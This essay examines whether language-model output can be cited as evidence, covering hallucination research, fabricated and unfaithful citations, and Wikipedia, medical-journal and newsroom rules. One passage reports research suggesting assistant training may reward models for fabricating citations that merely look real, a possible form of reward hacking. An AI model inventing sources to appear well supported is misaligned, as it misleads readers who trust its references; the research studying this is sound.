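# Citing AI output as evidence in public discourse: the rules, the reasons for them and their effects

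## What it means to offer AI output as evidence

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to write new text. People now use this text to support claims in encyclopedia articles, court papers, research and online arguments. Institutions disagree about whether it can count as a source, meaning whatever a writer points to as the reason to believe a claim. "AI output" here means any text from a language model, whether a writer quotes it, paraphrases it or pastes it in unmarked.

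An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A town council holds an online debate about repairing an old footbridge, and the year the bridge closed affects who has to pay. A resident writes, "I asked a chatbot, and it says the bridge closed in 1987," and nobody else in the debate knows the year.

### Five uses of the same sentence

As it stands, the comment uses the chatbot as an authority. The other residents are expected to believe 1987 because a chatbot produced it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people treat AI statements, argues that ordinary users treat AI as an authority by default, and that their habit of citing its output in discussions is one sign of this. Its evidence is informal observation, not a survey. It also allows that researchers and other careful users may treat every output as data to check.

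If the resident had written "look what you get when you ask a chatbot about our bridge", the same output would be a specimen, offered as evidence about the chatbot, and a wrong year might help her point. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, by the essayist Gwern, proposes a rule for online communities based on this difference. A writer may post unedited AI text as a sample, in a block quote, but a human must improve AI text posted for any other purpose.

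She could also treat the year as a lead and check it at the library. If she finds a newspaper report of the closure and cites it, the report is her source, and the chatbot only led her to look for it. She writes 1989 if that is the year the newspaper gives. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the discussion forum LessWrong counts text that results from such research as human writing, as long as the writer does not borrow the model's language.

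If the resident instead pastes the chatbot's paragraph under her own name, readers will assume that 1987 is something she knows. As the LessWrong post describes, someone may then ask why she is so confident, and she will have to reply that she did not write the sentence and, on rereading it, is not confident at all.

Hidden dependence is the hardest use to see. The resident cites a local history website in good faith, but the website's owner got the year from a chatbot. Requiring her to disclose AI use would not reveal this, because she has none to disclose. Biomedicine already has sources like that website. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Help with wording does not make a finding depend on a model, but an earlier audit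 of open-access papers by the same team flagged thousands of references that seem not to exist, including 18 of the 30 in one paper on urinary-diversion surgery. A reader who relies on that paper's account of the literature also relies on those references.

### How a model arrives at a year

A developer first trains a model to match the distribution of a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a sentence. After "the footbridge closed in", it gives some years a higher probability than others, and the system picks one without looking anything up.

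Why the result is so often plausible and false is the subject of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their explanation compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it by calling valid whatever the model gives more than a certain probability. They prove that, roughly,

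error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting.

The exact bound subtracts two corrections. One is the ratio of valid to false answers, which is small when one year is true and dozens are false. The other is the model's calibration error, which pretraining also tends to keep small. Sorting valid answers from false ones works well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but poorly for the year a footbridge closed, which nothing else about the bridge reveals.

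For arbitrary facts like this, a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of all birthdays wrong. The closing of a footbridge may have been reported in only one issue of a local paper, so a model is more likely to get it wrong than Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts.

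Kalai and colleagues stress that this does not make invention inevitable, since a system could answer "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them in later training and testing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right about 1987 therefore earns a tenth of a point on average by answering and zero by abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

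Models do learn to decline, but the mechanism can misfire. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since replaced, that leads the model to decline by default. A competing signal for familiar names switches the circuit off. The model declined to answer a question about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but when researchers artificially activated the signal for known answers, it said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the facts are not. This might happen with a bridge that appears on many tourist pages, none of which mentions a closure.

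With retrieval, the system first searches for documents and adds passages from them to the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. If the search finds the newspaper report, the model can copy the year from it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces errors but say it is no panacea, because the usual grading still rewards guessing when the search doesn't settle the question.

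### Where the citation comes from

A model answering from training alone may not cite a source, and may have no information from which to identify one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical account of how language models track truth, predicts that training preserves the general features of a practice more consistently than the identity of its sources. If so, a model can learn to write in the style of well-sourced text without retaining what the sources were.

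If someone asks for a citation anyway, the model can generate one the same way it generated the year. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the typical fabricated citation as correctly formatted and suited to the context, with real authors' names attached to a title that nobody published. For the bridge, the model might give a made-up headline and a date under the name of a real local newspaper.

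The counting argument does not fully explain this. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason why pretraining should lead a model to invent facts that tend to recur in the training text, and gave references to publications as an example. One would expect pretraining alone to cause errors mainly with obscure works. The results in *GhostCite* (2026) partly fit this. When the same prompts were repeated, the references that came back most often were to famous papers, while invented ones varied much more from run to run.

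Later training seems to add to the problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve models with downloadable weights. Some were base models, which had only been pretrained, and others had been trained further to act as assistants. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Training may have rewarded fabricated citations because they look as good as real ones to an evaluator who does not check. Naboulsi regards this as unproven, because a model that was simply obeying a request for sources would also supply text that looks like them.

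*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested models from three Chinese families without internet access and found that the 2026 versions gave far more citations, including more fake ones, than the 2025 versions. It offers another conjecture, that the newer models may have learned to cite while they had a search tool and kept the habit without one. No experiment has yet isolated that cause.

With retrieval, models mostly cite real documents instead of invented ones, but those documents may still be irrelevant. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a citation is correct, meaning that the document supports the statement, from whether it is faithful, meaning that the model relied on the document. A model may write an answer from its training and then attach whichever passage seems to fit.

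*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a small open model that answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still there. Planted words moved the citation for between 9% and 15% of claims across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% in a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The paper describes the Wikipedia result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the test doesn't quite support that claim. It measures how often planted words move a citation, and ordinary passages contain no planted words, though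 a keyword search will naturally return passages that share words with the answer.

A study of the internals of another small model suggests why four words can be enough. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones changed the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The internal state at the point of the answer mattered less than they had expected, so the citation may come from a process that runs alongside the answer rather than following from it. They studied one model on short factual questions, and larger systems may work differently.

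On this account, a model could cite a page about the bridge's opening in 1931 as the source for its closing in 1987, because the page repeats the bridge's name. A resident who opens the link finds a real page about the right bridge, but no closing date. If the page does give the date, it hardly matters to her whether the model used it, because she can rely on the page herself. Unfaithful citations mislead people who don't open the link and assume from its presence that the answer came from a source.

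### Testimony, instrument readings and documents

A chatbot's answer has the form of testimony, because it is a sentence in reply to a question, but it comes from a machine, as an instrument reading does. People believe testimony because a person who can answer questions vouches for it, and they believe an instrument reading because someone has shown that the machine works.

Philosophers disagree about how much the person behind a statement matters to whether we are justified in believing it. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an assurance view, on which a speaker who tells you something guarantees it to you, and the guarantee helps to justify your belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified by the reliability of the processes that produced it. They can point out that if a retired engineer tells the resident that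 the bridge closed in 1987, a passer-by who overhears seems to have just as good a reason to believe it, although the engineer guaranteed nothing to him. If only reliability matters, a machine could in principle be as good a source as a witness, but any justification that comes from a guarantee requires someone to give it.

One difference between a person's report and an instrument's reading is that we can hold the person responsible for a false report but do not strictly blame the instrument for getting things wrong, according to a summary of the philosopher Billy Wheeler's work in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Wheeler still thinks that some robots can testify, because people can place trust in them. Freiman (2024) prefers a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a system generates and delivers with no other human directly involved and that people experience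 much as they would a human's statements.

Treating the bridge claim as testimony means questioning the resident. According to the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, listeners want a person who asserts something to have a reputation at stake, to answer follow-up questions, and to be part of a chain that others can trace back to whoever first had grounds for the claim. The resident can stake her reputation on the year 1987, but when someone asks how she knows, that person can trace the chain only as far as the chatbot, unless she has since checked the year.

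If the chatbot's answer is offered as an instrument reading, the chatbot has to be tested. Someone would have to ask the same version, with the same settings, many questions about local closures and compare the answers with known dates. A good score on questions about capital cities would not be enough. Because a chatbot accepts any question, whereas a thermometer measures one quantity, people can reasonably disagree about which past successes are relevant to the question about the bridge. The wording of the question would also have to be kept constant, given the effect of a request for citations in Naboulsi's experiment.

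Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers can check a claim against a reliable published source, without having to rely on the speaker or the machine. Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains that the purpose is to let readers make sure nobody made the material up. The newspaper report would meet this requirement, but the resident's own memory of the barriers going up would not, however honest and accurate she is.

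Provenance is the record of where a text or claim came from and what was done to it. For the bridge claim, it would include the model's version, the prompt, the date, any passages the system retrieved and any later edits. The other residents can use the record to work out where to check the claim, though the year may be wrong even if the record is complete.

### Four views and the facts that divide them

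Each of four institutional views gives priority to a different one of these demands.

| View | Where it has its home | What it asks of the bridge claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is never a source | Wikipedia | A reliable published document that gives the year |
| A named person must answer for it | Journals and courts | Someone who signs the text and takes the blame if the year is wrong |
| Mark it and keep it apart | Discussion forums | A visible label, so that nobody mistakes the chatbot's words for the resident's |
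| Admit it once shown reliable | Evidence law | Proof that the system gets dates of this kind right |

The labels simplify; Wikipedia's information page on large language models, for instance, leaves room for AI-written works that a reliable publisher has checked for accuracy. Nor do the views exclude one another, because a forum's label settles whose words a reader is looking at, and a court's test of reliability settles whether to give them weight. An institution could demand both. Some of the disagreement is about what each institution is for, and evidence will not resolve that. The rest depends on five questions of fact:

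1. How often are AI answers and their citations wrong? A low and predictable error rate on questions like the one about the bridge would help the case for admitting them, while errors that nobody can predict would favour exclusion or a human check.
2. Does repetition hide a claim's machine origin? If 1987 passes from a chatbot to a blog and from the blog to a newspaper, a rule that asks for a published source may let it in.
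3. What do people do with a chatbot's verdict in an argument? A label protects readers who discount what it marks, and does much less for readers who defer to it.
4. Does AI text harm the models that developers later train on it? Researchers call the feared loss of accuracy and variety model collapse, and it would give forums and archives a reason to separate AI text even when the text is true.
5. Can anyone record or detect machine origin? Bans and labels both need an answer, since the resident who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph may not mention it.

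## Wikipedia and the view that AI text is never a source

English Wikipedia has one rule about citing AI text and another about writing with it. Suppose the footbridge has a Wikipedia article. An editor who writes "the bridge closed in 1987" herself and cites a chatbot's answer breaks the citation rule. If she finds the newspaper report, pastes in a chatbot's rewrite of it and cites the newspaper, she has a good source but breaks the writing rule. Each language edition sets its own rules. The volunteers who write the encyclopedia make them in public discussions, which an experienced editor closes by judging what the participants have agreed.

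### What an editor may cite

The citation rule is the section "Sources produced by machine learning" in Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources. It says a machine-written source can be acceptable if whoever uses it has checked it properly, since the text may draw on correct material. This is milder than the description on Wikipedia's information page on artificial intelligence, which calls it a section "against citing AI-generated content as sources". The section also warns editors about invented facts with respectable-looking references, including references to nonexistent newspaper articles with reporters' names.

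Wikipedia's information page on large language models is stricter. It tells editors not to cite AI-written works unless a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight published them and editors can verify that the outlet assessed their accuracy. The page has less authority, though, because information pages only explain Wikipedia's practices and are not policies or guidelines.

Wikipedia accepts only published sources, meaning ones made available to the public. This rule is older than the debate over AI text, and it already excludes an answer in someone's chat window, as well as an editor's own experience. Wikipedia also rejects most blogs, forum posts and wikis, including its own articles, so editors may not cite one Wikipedia article in support of another.

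Machine-made text from a well-known publisher is a harder case. Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources rates the "topic pages" on ScienceDirect, a database run by the academic publisher Elsevier, as generally unreliable. Software assembles those pages from quotations. An editor can still cite the publication a quotation came from, so the rating mainly means she has to spend time finding it.

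### How the writing rule came about

Within a week of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Wikipedia editor Richard Knipel used it to draft an article called "Artwork title", which still exists. Editors began work on a policy in 2023, but proposals for a general rule failed that year and again in 2024. Some opponents found the tools useful, and in 2023 the community judged a ban too harsh given the gains in productivity. Editors could still remove bad AI text under the general content policies, but they had to work out what was wrong with each piece.

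Wikipedia's editors agreed on how to delete AI text before they agreed on rules for writing with it. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes how, in August 2025, editors allowed administrators to delete unreviewed AI pages at once if they contained leftover chatbot wording or references that plainly could not be genuine. Wording such as "Here is your article about…" was a sign that the person who submitted the page had not proofread it. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a group of editors that cleans up AI text, called the measure a band-aid, since other AI articles could stay up for a week while editors discussed them.

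Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models dates from 24 November 2025, according to a note by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The first version stated that models can be useful tools but that editors should not use them "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It did not cover AI-generated paragraphs in existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

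The general prohibition came on 20 March 2026. The central sentence of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now reads: "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". The stated reason is that such text often violates core content policies, and the exceptions concern copyediting and translation. Almost nobody objected, though reports of the vote differ. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, by Emanuel Maiberg, gives 40 to 2, other reports give 44 to 2, and Adair mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors.

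Opinion had changed a lot in three years, apparently because of the workload. 404 Media quotes a complaint that more and more administrative reports concerned AI and that editors could not keep up. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an AI agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a human editor could, even one using AI. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the spirit of the rule but thought it was too lax.

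German Wikipedia had already adopted a ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* lists the ban's exceptions as machine translation, error detection and research.

English Wikipedia has since tightened its rules. In August 2026, editors extended speedy deletion to "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical indicators for recognising them, according to *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the *Signpost*. The test is now whether an LLM generated the page, rather than whether there are signs that nobody reviewed the text. In September, Wikipedia also began logging edits whose citations may come from an AI tool and warning people who paste in text containing a chatbot's metadata.

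### What the ban leaves room for

Editors may let a model suggest copyedits to their own writing and adopt some after review, provided that the model adds no content. The guideline's term for these changes was "refinements" just after the vote and "basic copyedits" a week later, in the text reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The information page on large language models explains the latter phrase narrowly, as correcting spelling, punctuation, capitals and simple formatting, and occasionally cutting a redundant word or splitting a long sentence. Anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting, which the ban covers.

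The reason for such caution is that a model can change the meaning of a sentence while tidying it. If the cited newspaper reports that the council closed the footbridge to cyclists in 1987, and the model shortens this to "closed in 1987", the reference no longer supports the sentence.

The translation exception applies to articles from another language's Wikipedia. Wikipedia's guideline on AI-assisted translation requires the finished article to reflect its sources fairly and to cite a reliable source for any claim likely to be challenged. Until the article is finished, an editor may keep the raw translation on a personal or draft page, tagged for review by a human skilled in both languages.

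The ban doesn't cover indirect use. An editor can ask a model to suggest an outline, critique an article, or check whether the summary box contradicts the text, and then judge the suggestions herself. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models also accepts AI help in finding sources, as long as the editor reads the sources and does the writing.

Under a separate norm for discussion pages, editors should not have a model write their comments, because Wikipedia settles disputes by finding out what people think. Other editors may strike out or collapse comments that a model obviously wrote. Non-native speakers may still use a model to check their grammar.

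### The case for keeping AI text out

Many Wikipedia editors work under pseudonyms, so a reader who doubts a sentence often cannot judge it by its author's reputation and must rely on the reference. She can check the sentence against a newspaper report, but if the reference is a chatbot, she can only ask the question again. Getting the same answer would show that the model is consistent, but the answer could still be wrong.

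The information page illustrates the danger with an invented animal, the "greater-toothed pademelon". Someone told Google's Gemini that these animals can be seen in Queensland wildlife preserves. Gemini's output repeated the claim and added that they are shy and nocturnal. It included details from an Australian Museum article about a real kind of pademelon, a small relative of the kangaroo. A spot check might well have confirmed those details without revealing that the animal was invented. The page argues that people who check a little and find nothing wrong tend to accept the rest, and that even a text that is 90% sound is a serious problem for an encyclopedia if the other 10% is false.

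A model also has no editorial record. Wikipedia judges a source by the work, its author and its publisher, and counts published corrections and a reputation for fact-checking in the source's favor. A newspaper builds such a record over years. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer about the footbridge before the user does, and the next version of the model may answer differently.

Anyone can test a model on thousands of known dates and publish the score, and a defender of AI could argue that this is more than most newspapers offer. A reader who sees a score of 95% still cannot tell whether the bridge's date is among the 5% that are wrong. The same is true of a newspaper, but a newspaper can print a correction that later readers will find.

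Developers train models on Wikipedia, and models sometimes cite it when a user asks for sources. A wrong date in the bridge's article could pass into a chatbot's answer and return to Wikipedia as apparent confirmation. This would be circular sourcing, in which the support for a claim leads back to the claim itself. AI influence on Wikipedia seems small so far. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang et al. (2026) estimate it at about 1% in certain categories of article, and warn that systems which retrieve answers from Wikipedia may work less well if AI text contaminates it.

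The most practical argument is that someone can paste in an AI-generated paragraph in seconds, while a volunteer who wants to check it has to find and read every source it cites. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports the view that quickly generated bogus content is a problem unless editors can delete it "just as quickly".

Wikipedia has responded by shifting the burden of proof. Once editors are certain or nearly certain that a text came from a model, they may act against it without identifying a specific error, and whoever wants to keep it must show that it complies with policy. According to the information page, editors often lack such certainty. Under the guideline, style alone does not justify sanctions, because some people write like a language model.

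Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content goes further and lets editors undo a whole series of edits without reviewing them. Editors can do this if the person who made the edits is blocked for AI use, has become inactive, or has disclosed the use and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise they need a consensus on a noticeboard. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that very likely came from AI. If that person was the only significant contributor to a page, an administrator can delete it after a deletion notice has been up for five days, unless someone removes the notice. Anyone can restore the material if they take responsibility for it by checking it against its sources and reworking it where necessary.

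The ban applies even to an editor who generates a paragraph and then checks every sentence against its source, though her text may be as good as any other. The argument for including her is that other volunteers cannot see her checking and would have to repeat it. The strength of that argument depends on how often AI text turns out to be bad when someone checks it.

### What checking found

Wiki Education, whose programmes bring in about 19% of the new active editors on English Wikipedia, has done this on a large scale. Its review of the previous year, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), reports that a detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, or about 6%, as AI text. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 going through the flagged articles.

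More than two-thirds of them failed verification. They contained plausible sentences that cited real and relevant sources, but the information was not in those sources. Most of the edits that the staff later reverted had looked acceptable at first glance. A reader can expose a fabricated citation by searching for its title, but can find this kind of fault only by reading the source.

One unsupported sentence was enough for an article to fail, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the sentences were wrong. It also covers only flagged articles. Without the same check on articles that newcomers wrote unaided, nobody can tell how much of the failure rate was due to AI. Wiki Education thinks longtime editors are unlikely to paste in chatbot text without checking it, so the result may not apply to them. The result also reflects only models available up to the middle of 2025.

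Even so, the problem persists with newer models. Six months after the review, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) still called verifiability a central concern. The organisation runs participants' edits through a detector and emails anyone whose text is flagged, but it treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

The review supports the writing rule more directly than the citation rule. These articles would not have broken a ban on citing chatbots, because they cited real publications, but those publications did not support the sentences they were cited for.

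### A chatbot as fact-checker

In the autumn of 2025, a *Signpost* experiment instead used a model to check articles written by humans. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) gave ChatGPT 5 a link to each day's featured article for 31 days from 5 October and asked it to find at least one error. Featured articles are the 0.1% of Wikipedia articles with the community's highest quality rating. Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits since 2003, verified the reported errors as best he could and found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31 articles, or 90%. By the time he published, he had corrected 35 errors, and he considered the vast majority serious.

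Ninety per cent of the articles had at least one real error, but a smaller share of the individual error reports were correct. A count of Bayer's verdicts on the 28 errors reported in the fifteen articles from 6 to 20 October shows that he accepted 18 and rejected six. The other four were inconclusive or did not apply.

One of the striking successes involved the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, which gave 70 floors in its summary box but 67 in its text. A vandal had apparently changed the number in the box in 2020, and the error had remained for five years.

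The failures could have damaged articles. ChatGPT reported that a reference in the article on the video game *Terraria* did not support the sales figure of 64 million. The cited report was mainly about another game, but it gave the figure, so an editor who trusted ChatGPT would have removed a good reference. In the article on the British fourpence, ChatGPT correctly pointed out that the coin had circulated alongside the threepence for about a decade, contrary to what the article claimed. It then suggested a corrected sentence but cited a source that did not support the correction.

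Bayer alone judged what counted as an error, and his prompt assumed there was one to find, which probably encouraged false alarms. He did not compare ChatGPT with a human proofreader. These limits affect the exact percentage more than the main finding, because other editors can check his corrections.

The experiment is good evidence for using AI as a source of leads. Bayer changed articles because of what he found when he checked, or in one case because five miles is about eight kilometres, not ten. None of these corrections needed to cite ChatGPT, and he did not use its suggested wording. Wikipedia's rules already allow this kind of work.

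It does not make ChatGPT a source. In those fifteen articles, an editor who acted on every report without checking would have acted on one false report for every three true ones. Newer models may be more accurate, but even if a model were always right, the reader of the bridge article would still have no document in which to check the year, and verifiability requires one.

The results fit less well with the idea that human authorship is itself a safeguard. Barkeep49, an influential editor who praised the March rule, told Adair he hoped readers would come to see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by humans. But humans wrote and reviewed the article on 70 Pine Street, and the wrong number still survived. Wikipedia's record of every edit did help, because Bayer could use it to trace the error to the edit that introduced it and undo another edit by the same person.

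In one case the verifiability rule may have protected an error. The article on the actor Chris Pratt listed him as second in *People* magazine's 2014 ranking of the sexiest men alive. According to ChatGPT, the magazine publishes no such ranking. Bayer thought this was probably right, but he marked the case inconclusive because an article in HuffPost, which Wikipedia generally treats as reliable, clearly supported Wikipedia's claim.

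### Newspapers that use AI

Wikipedia does not exclude a news outlet merely for using AI. If the local paper has a model draft a history of the footbridge and a journalist confirms the year in the paper's archive before publication, a Wikipedia editor may cite the article. If nobody at the paper checked the year, the article should not count as a reliable source, though it may look the same to a reader.

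The guideline on reliable sources acknowledges that readers may be unable to tell that a machine produced a text. Editors therefore have difficulty meeting the information page's condition that they verify the publisher's checks, and in most cases they can only go by the outlet's general reputation. For aggregators such as MSN and Yahoo News, whose feeds may be compiled by AI, editors are supposed to judge the original publisher instead.

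AI text can therefore become a source on Wikipedia, despite the view's name, once a trusted publisher has vouched for it. Wikipedia relies on publishers for much of its protection, but according to the information page, some have let AI misuse lower their standards. Editors can agree to deprecate an outlet, which largely bars its use, but they reserve this for outlets with a substantial history of fabrication or other serious errors. By then, the bridge's article may already give the wrong year and cite a newspaper for it.

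## Journals, court filings and the view that a named person must answer for AI text

A Wikipedia editor who cites a newspaper relies on someone there to have checked any text written by AI. Newsrooms, journals and courts have mostly given this responsibility to the person whose name is on the text. On this view, that person may use AI to find, draft or summarise material, but must check each claim, cite the underlying source (the document or data on which the AI answer rests, if there is one) and bear the consequences of any error.

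Holding a named person responsible has a practical advantage over a ban, because nobody has to work out how a text was written. If a surgeon's paper gives a wrong dose, the surgeon is at fault whether she misread a table or copied a chatbot. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes a policy statement from JAMA Network, a medical publisher, that makes authors answer for the accuracy of everything they submit, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans". The rule also makes the person who saved time by using the model do the checking.

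All of this depends on signers actually checking, and a signature looks the same whether they did or not.

### What medical journals require

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, ICMJE (2026) added Section V, on artificial intelligence. Its opening list of principles, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, makes humans responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped to write, because AI output can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. Humans must also cite the appropriate sources, since an AI tool may reuse other people's work without credit.

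A chatbot may not be listed as an author because, according to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors are responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, and a chatbot cannot be. This reasoning applies no matter how much of the paper the chatbot wrote.

Authors who used AI must disclose it when they submit. They describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the appropriate section of the paper. They should name the tool and its purpose. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

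ICMJE's rule on citing AI is a single sentence: "Referencing AI-generated material as the primary source is not acceptable." ICMJE does not define "primary source" there. The natural reading is that a chatbot's answer cannot be the evidence for a claim about the world. Applying the rule to a study of chatbots would be odd, because such a study has to quote their answers as data. The word "primary" might let an author cite a chatbot alongside a proper source, but the extra citation would give readers nothing more to check.

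ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask about AI use and warns that authors may not disclose it even when asked. It says AI spell-checking is generally acceptable, but editors have to judge AI-generated content in the context of the work.

### Where publishers differ

Publishers agree that an AI cannot be an author. Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks to researchers, looked at 49 policies and found none that allows it (*Science (AAAS) AI Policy*). The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took this position early, in *Authorship and AI tools* (2023). One journal's *Generative AI Policy* reproduces COPE's reasons, some of them legal. A model is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors are liable for breaches of publication ethics, even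 in the parts a tool produced.

COPE has since connected this to retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that, under COPE's 2025 guidelines, journals should retract work when they cannot establish who is accountable for it or when they find misrepresentation. Misrepresentation includes undisclosed AI use, so an author may have a paper retracted for that alone.

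Publishers disagree about whether authors may use AI for their references. JAMA Network's August 2026 rules forbid authors to use AI to generate or format references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Editors had seen a growing number of submissions with plausible citations to papers that do not exist. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, lets authors generate references with AI if they make sure that the references are relevant, accurate and truthful, according to its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. The *Science* journals don't require authors to declare that AI helped them gather references.

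The difference matters less than it seems to, because JAMA Network still allows AI in literature searches if authors disclose it, so authors can use a model to find a paper. An author who then opens the paper and takes the citation details from its first page complies with all three policies. An author who never opens it breaks JAMA Network's rule only if a model produced the reference, and an editor can't tell from a correctly formatted reference whether one did. The ban is probably most useful after a fabricated citation is discovered, because the author can no longer argue that the tool was allowed.

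*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk instead of by tool. Polishing language is green. Comparing results with the existing literature is amber, so authors must verify and disclose it. Red covers fabricated citations, output that nobody can verify, and conclusions from a model that authors present as their own. An author who presents an AI-generated conclusion as their own breaks the rule even if they have checked it and found it correct.

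JAMA Network no longer allows authors to draft opinion pieces or letters to the editor with AI. Its editors had noticed a surge in these submissions, often from people without expertise in the topic. Checking the text wouldn't be enough, since readers of an opinion piece want to know what its author thinks.

In January 2023 the editor-in-chief of *Science*, Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reports that the journals later dropped the ban but kept a rule that the sources their papers cite may not be authored "in whole or in part" by AI tools. Read literally, this rule could exclude much of the recent literature, because many papers show signs of AI-assisted writing. The rule is workable if "authored" refers to the names on the paper, since it then excludes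 only works that list an AI as an author.

### From a chatbot's answer to a citation

Suppose a doctor is writing a paper about road injuries near the footbridge and wants to compare the years before and after it closed. A chatbot tells her that the bridge closed in 1987. When she asks for a source, it gives her a headline from the local newspaper.

She looks for the headline in the library's archive and doesn't find it, so she drops that reference. She then searches for the bridge's name and finds a different report, from March 1987. The headline says the council has closed the bridge, but the third paragraph explains that the closure applies to cyclists and that pedestrians can still cross. Two years later, the paper reported that the council had closed the bridge to everyone. If she had read only the 1987 headline, she would have cited a real report for the false claim that the bridge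 was closed to everyone that year.

She now has to change her sentence to say that the council closed the bridge to cyclists in 1987 and to pedestrians in 1989, and she cites one report for each date. She copies the newspaper's name, the date, the headline and the page number from the reports themselves. She does not cite the chatbot, because none of her claims relies on it any more.

The chatbot may still be mentioned elsewhere in the paper. Under ICMJE's rules, she discloses in her cover letter and in the paper that she used a chatbot to look for the date. A JAMA Network journal would require the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, a description of what it did, and a statement that she takes full responsibility. *Science* would probably not require any disclosure, since it exempts literature searches. The two newspaper references would be the same under all three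 policies.

Finally, her name is on the paper, so a reader who has a photograph of people crossing the bridge in 1990 knows whom to write to.

### Newsrooms

The doctor relied on a reporter's account of a council decision. If the newspaper had instead used AI to write a history of the bridge, the value of that history would depend on the newsroom's own rules. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports appear in many other outlets, told its staff in 2023 to treat any output from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". Amanda Barrett wrote in *Standards around generative AI* that journalists must apply AP's usual sourcing standards before they publish any of it. A reporter would therefore treat a chatbot's claim that the bridge closed in 1987 roughly as she would a stranger's phone tip. She may find it useful, but she looks for a record before she prints the year.

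At that time, AP staff could experiment with ChatGPT but did not use it to create publishable content. AP relaxed its guidelines in July 2026. Journalists may now use AI for early research, translation, transcription, document summaries and headlines, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). They must review all output and may not use AI as a substitute for verifying sources.

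It matters a good deal whether "review" means reading the AI text or checking it against its source. A journalist can read an AI summary of forty pages of council minutes and find it clear and plausible, but she has to go back to the minutes to find out whether it is right.

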